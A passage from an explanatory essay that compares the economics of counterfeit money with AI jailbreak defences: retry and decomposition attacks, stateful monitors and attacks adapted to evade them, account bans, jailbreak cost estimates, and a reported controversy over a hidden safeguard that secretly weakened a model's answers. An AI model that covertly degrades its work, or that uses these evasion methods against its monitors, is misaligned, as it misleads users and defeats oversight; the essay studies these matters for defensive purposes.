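Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues (2014) proved in *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* that the scheme is unsafe even if the bank destroys the notes it rejects, a precaution Lutomirski had thought would be enough. The forger links a qubit on the note to a qubit of his own, called a probe, so weakly that the note hardly changes. The note nearly always passes the bank's test, and the bank's measurement then restores it to its original state. Depending on the state of the note's qubit, the probe either turns a little further with every test or ends up back where it started. At the end, the forger measures the probe to learn about that state.

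If the probe turns by a small angle *δ* each time, the forger needs about π/(2*δ*) tests, and the bank catches him in each with a probability of at most *δ*². The total risk is therefore at most about π*δ*/2. With *δ* = 0.01 he needs 157 tests and runs a risk of up to 1.6%. With *δ* = 0.001 he needs 1,571 tests, but the maximum risk falls to 0.16% because each test disturbs the note so much less. These figures are for checking whether one qubit is in one particular state, and he has to repeat the procedure for the rest.

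Nagaj and colleagues recommend replacing the note after every successful test with one that has a new serial number. Whatever the forger has learned then concerns a note he no longer has. Aaronson and Christiano found another solution, a type of note that only the bank can check and that stays secure however often a forger has it tested.

They also designed notes that anyone could check, like a watermark. Each note is a quantum state that combines all the bit strings in a secret set. Two membership tests, one before and one after a mathematical operation called a Fourier transform, together identify the correct state. The bank publishes a way to run these tests that is meant to keep the set secret.

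Physics alone cannot protect such a note, because a forger with unlimited computing time could search for a state that the published test accepts. The scheme therefore has to assume that the search would take too long. Aaronson and Christiano proved this for an idealised version in which forgers can run the tests but cannot see how they work. Their practical version relied on an unproven assumption about polynomials, and *Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (2017) describes it as broken. That paper explores a repair using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but not understand it. According to *Impersonating Quantum Secrets over Classical Channels* (2026), every known scheme with a public test still depends on strong or untested assumptions.

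A classifier that anyone can download is a public test of this kind, since attackers can search on their own computers for harmful text that it accepts. Designers of quantum money try to show that such a search would take impossibly long. Nobody has shown this for a classifier, and successful jailbreaks suggest that the search is feasible.

### Confiscation and free retries

Ordinary banks make testing expensive by keeping suspect notes. In the example with 20 features, about half of the forger's tests fail, so if the machine kept every reject he would lose about ten genuine €50 notes, or only €500. The greater danger for him is being identified, because a euro-area bank reports the customer along with each suspect note. If each report gave the police a one-in-five chance of identifying him, he would have only an 11% chance of remaining unidentified after ten reports.

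A user loses nothing when a request is refused. He still has the text, and he can edit it and try again within seconds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. An attacker who learns from the refusals needs fewer attempts.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied how much these free retries matter. In their model, an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable alone and sends them from identities that the service cannot connect. Honest users also make the same requests for their own reasons.

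If the attacker follows a fixed plan and never retries, the service may have a useful defence when honest users return under accounts it recognises, because a request from a new identity is then a warning sign. If honest users also arrive under new identities, the service can't tell them from the attacker, so stronger protection necessarily blocks more of them. Retries defeat the defence even when the service recognises its honest users. Sun and colleagues proved that for any fixed low rate of refusing honest users, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows. This holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power and understands perfectly what each request would provide.

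Their experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same help. The defences were allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences the team tried either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest requests. An attacker who learned from the verdicts succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

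The proof depends on the attacker having a free supply of identities that the service can't link, so a defender should try to change that. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, imposing a cost on each new one, delaying verification and controlling how people use the answers. Banks can link identities reliably whenever customers pay notes into named accounts.

### Linking related requests

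To find where a classifier draws the line, an attacker has to send many similar requests. A stateful defence tries to detect this by recording past requests and checking each new one against them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued that such records could give defenders an advantage they don't get from checking items one at a time. The early systems protected image classifiers, where near-copies of a picture are easy to recognise. Sentences are harder to compare because an attacker can change every word and keep the meaning.

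The UK AI Security Institute now recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that looks at one interaction at a time may not be enough. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real campaign against thirty targets in which attackers gave Claude many small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

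Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as traffic arrives. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. A second program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a request looks suspicious, or enough moderately suspicious ones have built up in its group, a language model checks whether the related requests together form an attack.

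In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. It added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks during two months of red-teaming, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. However, the tests mixed each harmful conversation with only 10 or 100 harmless ones. Real attacks are presumably much rarer, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

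Sabolić and colleagues tested the same design against automated attacks on a classifier. When the classifier judged each attempt separately, two existing attacks succeeded on 77% and 80% of the test requests. With the grouping monitor, they succeeded on 0% and 9%. The team then adapted the attacks either to avoid the grouping or to make a group of attacks look harmless. The adapted attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests.

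The test favored the attackers in some respects. The monitor had no account information, and the attacks could make 9,600 or 250,000 attempts per request, depending on their type. In the main test of one method, the attackers also used the defender's own grouping settings. A company that saw one customer make thousands of nearly identical attempts would have other reasons to stop them.

Grouping can also harm the many honest users who ask similar questions, such as students with the same assignment. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which resemble an attacker's small changes to one picture. In the design that Sabolić and colleagues tested, once the monitor judges a group harmful, every later request that falls into that group is blocked. Attackers can exploit this by getting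 an ordinary topic blocked for everyone, hoping to force the developer to switch the monitor off. A developer could limit the damage by sending requests in a blocked group to a second check instead of refusing them.

### Limits on accounts

Banning an account is a developer's closest equivalent to confiscation. The UK AI Security Institute ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten standard accounts banned. Suppose an attack needs 100,000 attempts, the classifier blocks half of them, and the developer closes an account after ten blocks. The attacker would then need 5,000 accounts. Unless the developer can link those accounts, they look like 5,000 separate customers who were each blocked ten times.

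A ban also has the weakness that Nagaj and colleagues found in confiscation, because it punishes only failed attempts. An attacker who could learn from attempts that are rarely blocked would keep his accounts much longer.

A strict limit affects specialists most. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 5% of exchanges in chemistry and biology. At that rate, a toxicologist would reach ten blocks after an average of 200 exchanges. The developer could count only the blocks from the past week, but a toxicologist with 100 exchanges a week would still reach ten in about 3% of weeks, and so probably at least once a year. It would be fairer to have someone review the account before closing it, or to set a higher limit for verified professionals.

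A developer could instead cap how many sensitive requests an account can send per day. Honest users might mind a short wait less than a ban, and a cap would slow an attack that needs thousands of attempts. But it would also interrupt a researcher with a deadline, and an attacker with many accounts could get around it.

### Late and uninformative verdicts

Defenders can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. Banks already do this to some extent. A euro-area bank may credit a customer for a doubtful note before anyone has examined it, so a forger who sees the money arrive in his account cannot tell whether the note passed.

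A developer can delay a decision about an account in the same way. If it reviews suspicious conversations and closes the account a week later, the attacker cannot easily tell which attempt gave him away. Reviewing later does not work for deciding whether to answer a request, because a dangerous answer does its harm once the user has it. The developer could hold back every answer until a slow check has finished, but then all the honest users would have to wait too.

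Random errors are another way to confuse an attacker, though a poor one. Suppose the machine in the example with 20 features deliberately gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The forger can test each feature nine times and go by the majority. He would need 180 tests instead of 20, which matters little if tests are free, and would have a 98% chance of getting all 20 features right. Meanwhile the machine would accept a tenth of the forgeries and reject a tenth of all genuine notes, which honest customers would not put up with for long.

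Honest users lose less if the developer removes only the details they don't need. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and take the same time, to hide which layer of a defence responded. A refusal still reveals that some layer did. To hide that too, a developer has to conceal the verdict itself, as Anthropic tried to do in June 2026.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, described another safeguard that users would not see. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind, the model would still respond, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling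 them. This covered, for example, work on the systems that train such models or the design of specialised chips. Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* drew attention to the passage.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the covert safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible by having flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

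Anthropic defended the hidden version by pointing to the leakage problem. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and with very few false positives. The system card justified the restriction itself on the grounds that Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would also affect those most willing to break the terms.

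Critics answered that users must be able to tell whether a tool is doing what they asked. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may waste weeks on it or publish a wrong result. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would obstruct academic research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was preventing others from doing.

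Some critics judged the secrecy separately from the restriction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

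Central banks' practice supports the critics on secrecy. A central bank conceals what its sensors measure, but a customer whose note is counterfeit eventually learns that he has lost the money. Anthropic disclosed that its check existed but concealed the result. An honest user could not complain about a mistake he could not see, so the company would have lost an important way of discovering false positives. Outsiders also could not verify its expectation that there would be very few.

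The secrecy probably protected less than it seemed to. A well-funded rival had read about the safeguard in the system card and could compare Fable's answers with other models' to see where they were unexpectedly poor. A student with one account would have found this comparison much harder. Still, comparing answers is slower and less certain than reading a notice, so hiding the verdict would have slowed such a rival down somewhat.

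Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards would be easier to work around. It would have to block more broadly to keep them robust, and it warned users to expect more false positives until its classifiers improved.

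## What an attack costs and what it earns

A rival could have worked around Fable 5's safeguard if the result had been worth the trouble. Most attackers weigh cost against gain in some way, so even a check that people can beat stops anyone who would spend more beating it than they would get back. Economists have worked this out in detail for counterfeit money. Researchers have begun to measure what it costs to find a jailbreak, but nobody has yet measured what one earns.

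### The forger's choice

Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, treat forgery as a contest between two groups. Forgers decide whether to start and how good to make their notes. Recipients, meaning everyone who takes cash, decide how carefully to look. A forger who makes *x* notes of face value *N* has an expected profit of

*f*(*v*) × *x* × *N* − *c*(*q*) − *L*.

Here *v* is the verification rate, and *f*(*v*) is the fraction of the notes that get into circulation, which falls as *v* rises. The cost of reaching quality *q* is *c*(*q*), and *L* is the expected cost of punishment. Without police to seize notes, *f*(*v*) is 1 − *v*.

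Forgers improve the quality of their fakes until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in. The model assumes that anyone can take up forgery. As long as forgery is profitable, more people try it, recipients come across more fakes and check notes more carefully, and a smaller share of the fakes pass. This continues until profit reaches zero.

### The recipient's choice

The verification function, *v* = *V*(*e*, *q*), gives the chance of catching a fake of quality *q* with effort *e*. Quercioli and Smith assume that only the ratio of effort to quality matters, so if forgers double the quality, recipients must double their effort to catch the same share. The effort needed is then *e* = *q* × *χ*(*v*), where *χ* rises more and more steeply as *v* increases.

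A recipient loses the value of a note only if the note is fake, he misses it, and the next person or bank catches it. He therefore chooses his effort to minimise

*e* + *κ* × (1 − *v*) × *δ* × *N*,

where *κ* is the counterfeiting rate, the share of notes changing hands that are fake, and *δ* is the discovery rate, the chance that someone catches a fake the next time it changes hands. In a town where nobody checks, a fake is as good as a real note and looking closely is wasted effort. The more carefully other people check, the more reason each person has to do the same.

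At the best level of effort, a little more checking costs exactly as much as it saves. This gives the counterfeiting rate:

*κ* = *q* × *χ*′(*v*) / (*δ* × *N*).

The formula's numerator is the marginal checking cost, which is the cost of raising the verification rate slightly. Its denominator is the discovery rate times the value of the note. The zero-profit condition determines how hard recipients must check, and the formula then gives how common fakes must be for people to bother checking that hard.

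The model leaves out false positives, where a recipient mistakes a real note for a fake. People made this mistake in the British and Dutch experiments, so careful checking has a larger downside than the model includes.

### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith illustrate the model with *c*(*q*) = *q*^A and *χ*(*v*) = *v*^B, taking A = 5, B = 3, *x* = 2 and *L* = 10, with no police. The two conditions on the forger then give

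*v* = (15/16) × (1 − 5/*N*) and *q*⁵ = (*N* − 5)/8.

Forgery starts only above $5, because two fake $5 notes would just cover the $10 legal cost even if both passed. For a $20 note, the verification rate is 0.70, so about 30% of fakes pass. Two fake $20 notes therefore bring in $11.88 on average, which exactly covers the $1.88 production cost and the $10 legal cost.

The counterfeiting rate also depends on banks. In the example, a quarter of notes go to a bank at each step, and banks catch 80% of the fakes they receive. The equations give these values:

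| Note | Verification rate | Quality | Effort per note | Counterfeiting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 0.47 | 0.91 | $0.09 | 10.9% |
| $20 | 0.70 | 1.13 | $0.39 | 11.6% |
| $50 | 0.84 | 1.41 | $0.85 | 7.2% |
| $100 | 0.89 | 1.64 | $1.16 | 4.5% |

Forgers make better fakes of $100 notes than of $20 notes, but recipients increase their effort faster, so the verification rate still rises. It approaches 15/16, or about 0.94, so some fakes pass no matter how valuable the note is. The caption to the paper's graph gives the limit as 0.8, which does not follow from the formula. The counterfeiting rate peaks near $15 and then falls, because even a small risk of losing $100 makes people look closely.

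Only the shapes of these curves are meant to be realistic. Quercioli and Smith put the actual counterfeit rate for the dollar at about one note in 10,000, and the National Research Council cites an estimate for 2002 that is one-twentieth of that.

### Heavier penalties and laxer checks

In the model, a higher penalty reduces both forgery and checking. If the legal cost in the example doubles to $20, the counterfeiting rate for $20 notes falls from 11.6% to 6.2%, and the verification rate falls from 70% to 47%. With a heavier penalty, forgers need to pass a larger share of their notes to break even. Fewer people take up forgery, so recipients meet fewer fakes and check less, until the remaining forgers break even again.

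Honest people gain from this because they come across fewer fakes and put 11 cents' worth of effort into each note instead of 39. But a forger who doesn't care about the penalty gains too. A foreign state that wanted to damage the currency would now get 53% of its fakes past the first recipient instead of 30%, or about 54% if it kept making fakes of the higher quality that forgers chose before.

Making notes easier to check has no such drawback. In the model, it reduces the effort people put into checking, the quality of counterfeits and the counterfeiting rate, and it raises the verification rate. Cheaper forgery has nearly the opposite effects, and Quercioli and Smith use this to explain what happened to the dollar in the 1990s.

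### What the Secret Service's records show

Their data, mostly from the Secret Service, cover every counterfeit note recorded in the United States from 1995 to 2004. About 5.6 million were seized and 8.5 million were passed. Forgery with scanners and colour printers spread very quickly at the start of this period. The table shows the digital share of passed notes (excluding counterfeits from Colombia), the number passed each year per million in circulation (averaged over 1990–2007), and an estimate of what a fake could sell for.

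| Note | Digital, 1995 | Digital, 1998 | Digital, 2004 | Passed per million | Highest street price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25.0% | 85.1% | 98.1% | 19 | $3.37 |
| $10 | 4.1% | 85.4% | 97.8% | 71 | $5.95 |
| $20 | 13.9% | 88.2% | 98.5% | 72 | $9.30 |
| $50 | 30.5% | 84.9% | 87.2% | 50 | $19.20 |
| $100 | 12.1% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 81 | $35.70 |

The digital shares for 1995 are well above the National Research Council's figure of less than 1%. The two sources cover different sets of notes, which may explain the gap.

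As digital forgery spread, the seized-passed ratio (the number of notes seized for each one passed) fell by about 80% for $5, $10 and $20 notes between 1995 and 1998. From 1970 to 1985, police seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it circulated, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20%. In the model, cheaper equipment lets a forger break even on a less valuable note, and under plausible conditions a larger share of fakes passes. A simpler explanation is that someone who prints a few notes at a time has no stockpile for the police to find. Either would lower the seized-passed ratio, so the ratio can't be used to tell them apart.

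Quercioli and Smith derive street prices from the zero-profit condition. If forgers only break even, the average cost of a fake equals its face value times its chance of passing, and they treat this as the most it could sell for. A fake $5 note could sell for up to 67% of its face value and a fake $100 note for up to 36%, because larger notes pass less often. An official at the Bank of Canada told them that these prices were realistic. From the same data, they estimate that the marginal cost of checking peaks at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note. People evidently put very little effort into checking, which makes sense at these counterfeiting rates.

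Better evidence for the theory comes from the Federal Reserve, which finds the fakes that everyone else has missed. From $1 to $50, its share of the fakes found is larger for smaller notes, even though those fakes are the crudest and one would expect shops and banks to stop most of them. People hardly look at a $1 note, so even a poor copy can get past them. The pattern does not hold at $100, perhaps because bank tellers miss more of the very good copies.

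A sudden rise in forgers' costs sharply reduced counterfeiting in Canada, but only temporarily. When the country introduced multicoloured notes between 1970 and 1976, few forgers could print in colour, and the rate of passed counterfeits fell by 93% to 99%, depending on the note.

### Hours spent finding a jailbreak

The closest equivalent to what a counterfeiter spends on quality is the work of finding a jailbreak. In Anthropic's red-teaming of its layered classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of input and output classifiers. The people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Red-teamers found one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier that replaced the pair, after 100 hours. Against the final system, they found one serious vulnerability after 30 hours, but it fell short of a universal jailbreak.

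These times leave out everyone who tried and failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the one vulnerability they found cost $3,000 for the person who found it and about $174,000 for the whole group. An attacker who doesn't know whether he will succeed should expect a cost closer to the second figure. But a single discovery is weak evidence for an estimate, and experts with automated tools did better against an earlier version than the bounty hunters had.

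The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold rise between two models in the effort needed to break their safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's experts needed ten minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second. The attack on the first model was already public, while the second required a new one, so the figures compare the time to find and reuse someone else's work with the time to invent an attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

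The institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how hard it is to break (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). It attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies likewise credits targeted investment, such as separate classifiers.

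Companies do not spread that investment evenly. The institute usually finds it much easier to break the same model's safeguards on subjects other than biological misuse. People who are paid in cash also check high-value notes more carefully, but they do so to avoid losing their own money.

Results from 2026 show no steady rise in the effort an attack takes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.5 for malicious cybersecurity requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from testing the final version. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, some within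 hours.

### A price in dollars

The safety research organisation FAR.AI has put prices on universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models from four developers on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields. A program assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

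The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. The red-teamer's candidates yielded far more, with 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is 95% confident that finding one in any single field, if one exists among attacks of this kind, would cost more than $14,200.

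The estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidates the attacker tries and the number of attempts per candidate. It is higher when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to come across one idea that has ten versions than any one of ten different ideas. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only if at least half succeed. Without the first test, finding a jailbreak for Grok on chemical weapons would cost $719 instead of $102. Developers save compute in the same way when they use a classifier that needs little compute to choose which conversations to send to one that needs more.

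These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. That probably explains why the UK institute could break GPT-5.6 within hours while FAR.AI's search found nothing, though OpenAI also fixed the weaknesses the institute had found before the model was released.

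The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but some may have gone uncounted because FAR.AI's automatic graders missed a third of the true successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Reaching that threshold was still possible, since the graders passed ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier version of Grok.

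An attacker who needs only one harmful answer, rather than an all-purpose jailbreak, can expect to spend less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 tries to get a first success with Gemini 4 Neon and 71 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

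Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Someone who wants an answer that several models could give will use the one that is cheapest to break, so a defense that costs $14,200 to break is of little use if another model gives the same help for $58. A strong classifier mainly protects the abilities that its own model has and easily broken models lack. A forger has less choice, because fake notes meant for a shop in Ottawa have to be Canadian dollars.

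### Automated attackers

FAR.AI's attacker pays for computing instead of an expert's time, which can be much cheaper. At the invented wage of $100 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $600, about ten times the estimated cost for Grok. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop interview from September 2026, describes other advances in automation: jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and then used successfully on leading ones, and AI attackers trained to jailbreak models.

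Two recent theoretical models help to show what cheaper attacks would do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race between an attacker and a defender to find the same flaw. (In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds.) The attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *W* × *r* / *k*,

where *m* is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and *μ* the rate at which it repairs them. *W* is the value of success to the attacker, *r* the productivity of the attacker's search and *k* the cost of searching. Below that level, the chance that the attacker gets in is one minus the square root of the left side divided by the right.

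If the left side is a quarter of the right, the attacker succeeds half the time. AI tools that made the attacker's search four times as productive would raise this to 75%. The defender could restore the original odds by both finding and repairing flaws twice as fast, and the same tools might help it do so. In the model, attackers may also search harder at first to keep up as the defender improves, so a rise in attempts doesn't necessarily mean that a defence is failing.

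The second model concerns mobile networks, but its argument applies more widely. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) shows that better defences make ordinary methods profitable for fewer attackers. They also increase what a capable attacker gains by inventing a new method, because the old ones earn less. The gain depends on the difference between the squares of the new and old yields. Suppose a new method yields 0.9 and each unit of that difference is worth $10,000. If better defences cut the yield of the old methods from 0.8 to 0.2, the gain from inventing the new one rises from $1,700 to $7,700. If the new method costs $5,000 to develop, it is worth developing only after the defences improve.

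Ordinary office equipment is good enough to counterfeit a $20 bill, while the supernote, a very high-quality counterfeit, imitates the $100 bill. Making jailbreaks require more skill and money should therefore drive away amateurs first. The remaining attackers will be fewer but, on average, more skilled and better funded.

### The ability an attack destroys

Some jailbreaks make the model less competent because it has to handle the disguise as well as the question. This makes every answer less reliable for the attacker, much as a forger's method might spoil some of the sheets. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

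Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five tests of mainly biological knowledge and reasoning. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason at length, lost 7.7%. A stronger model has less trouble understanding a disguised question. Accuracy generally fell more on tests that needed more reasoning than on tests of recall.

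With many of the jailbreaks, attackers got worse answers in exchange for getting past the classifier, but the UK institute's automated attack did not involve that trade-off. Against three models that Anthropic guards with classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts through and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The versions that evaded the classifier best did not reduce accuracy more than the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

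Small losses in accuracy add up over a long project. If a model normally gets 90% of its answers right and a project needs 20 right answers in a row, the chance of success is about 12%. Losing 7.7% of that accuracy cuts the chance to 2.4%, and losing 33.1% cuts it to about one in 25,000. The automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%, which would leave the chance at 8%. These figures exaggerate the protection, since an attacker can ask again or check an answer elsewhere, though a novice might not know which answers to doubt. In a preliminary test on a longer task, with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%.

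### How many times a jailbreak works

Quercioli and Smith already treat the forger's cost as a lump sum spread over *x* notes in their profit equation. The forger cannot make *x* very large, because each attempt to pass a note risks discovery. They quote the journalist Jason Kersten, who says that if you flood the market with a million dollars in fakes, the Secret Service will be "all over you very quickly".

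A jailbreak has no such built-in limit, because it is nearly free to reuse or copy. If *x* in the worked example were 2,000 instead of 2, forgery would pay on any note worth more than half a cent. A jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find would cost $1,420 per use if it worked ten times and $1.42 if it worked 10,000 times. People who copy it pay none of the original cost, so they may use it for things that would never have been worth the cost of finding it.

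The developer's response limits *x* for a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of any that had circulated widely. The underlying idea often still works, so the next attacker has to adapt it but doesn't have to discover a new one. Someone who makes money from a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, just as a forger has a reason not to flood the market, while someone who wants attention has a reason to publish it.

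### Frequent small harms and rare severe ones

The economics of counterfeiting applies well to crimes that pay in small amounts. Suppose a fraudster uses a jailbroken model to write scam messages. The jailbreak costs him $278 and lasts for 1,000 requests, and each request that gets past the classifier earns him $2. If half get through, he earns $1,000 and keeps $722. If the developer improves the classifier until only a tenth get through, he earns $200, which is less than the jailbreak cost, so he has no reason to continue.

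The same filter would do little against someone who needs only one answer to cause a catastrophe. If he has a 10% chance on each of 20 independent attempts, he has an 88% chance of getting it. He isn't trying to make a profit, so the developer can't stop him by making the attack cost more than it earns. The attack would have to cost more than he can afford or need more skill than he has. Heavy penalties may not deter him either, and in Quercioli and Smith's model heavier penalties come with weaker checks, which would make his task easier. An AI developer can avoid weakening its checks by setting its classifier's strictness for the attacks it fears most, even if it sees few of them.

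A developer should therefore judge its defences against fraud and weapons misuse by different measures. For fraud, the most important measures are the average miss rate and the number of requests an attacker can send before someone stops him. For weapons, the average can mislead, because it could be low even if one jailbreak works every time. The developer needs to know how much the attack would cost the most capable person likely to try it, and whether another model would give the same help for less.

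Few catastrophes would depend on a single answer. If a weapon takes dozens of correct answers, as well as materials and laboratory work, a classifier that misses a moderate share of harmful requests is still a serious obstacle to anyone without a universal jailbreak. Cyberattacks may need fewer steps outside the model, so this protection is weaker against them.

A defence that someone will eventually beat can still be useful because beating it takes time. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a given level of ability becomes cheaper to build every year, so people will sooner or later get it from a model without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay people's access to that ability, and the institute calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. A good classifier might add about forty hours to one attack, which would not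 be much of a buffer. Making attacks expensive enough to deter all but a few well-funded groups might hold off everyone else until safeguards outside the model are ready.

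## Controls on equipment, materials and people

Much of the protection against forgery lies outside the note itself. Manufacturers design colour copiers to block the copying of banknotes, and detectives trace fakes to the people who printed them. AI developers are building similar safeguards around their models, partly because testers keep finding ways past the classifiers.

### The counterfeiting flow model

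The National Research Council's flow model shows where each safeguard acts. Each stage in the life of a false note has a variable that a defender can try to change:

| Stage | Variable | Control on counterfeit money | Closest match for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | *ρ*, dollars of fakes made per year | Copy-blocking software, restricted paper and ink | Obstacles to developing a jailbreak, such as limits on accounts |
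| Stockpile | *c*, dollars seized per year | Police raids | Account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |
| Passing | *s*, share of attempts that succeed | Security features, trained cashiers | Safety classifiers |
| Circulation | *θ*, attempts per year to spend each fake again | Checks by each new recipient | Checks on what a user does next, such as screening of DNA orders |
| Removal | *β*, yearly rate at which banks remove fakes | Sorting machines | None, since a developer cannot recall an answer |

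The model's main result is *y*, the amount in circulation once the flows have settled down. Each year *ρ* − *c* dollars of fakes leave the stockpile for a first attempt, and *s*(*ρ* − *c*) get into circulation. They leave again when a bank removes them, at a rate of *βy*, or when an attempt to spend them fails, at a rate of *θ*(1 − *s*)*y*. Setting the inflow equal to the outflow gives

*y* = *s*(*ρ* − *c*) / (*β* + *θ*(1 − *s*)).

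Suppose forgers make $100 million a year, police seize $20 million, half of all attempts succeed, *θ* is 50 and *β* is 10. About $1.1 million is then in circulation at any time. Cutting the success rate by a quarter reduces that amount by 36%, because fewer fakes enter circulation and those that do leave sooner. Cutting production by a quarter reduces it by 31%, and raising *β* by a quarter reduces it by only 7%.

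Removing fakes faster doesn't reduce the losses either. Each fake that enters circulation costs one person its face value, however often it changes hands, so the yearly loss is *s*(*ρ* − *c*), or $40 million in the example. Similarly, the flow of harmful answers matters most for an AI developer.

Someone who notices a counterfeit note may report it or quietly keep it. Either response takes the note out of circulation, but only a report helps the police find its maker. Similarly, a classifier that blocks a request without recording it stops that request but doesn't help investigators find the sender.

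### Copiers and software that refuse banknotes

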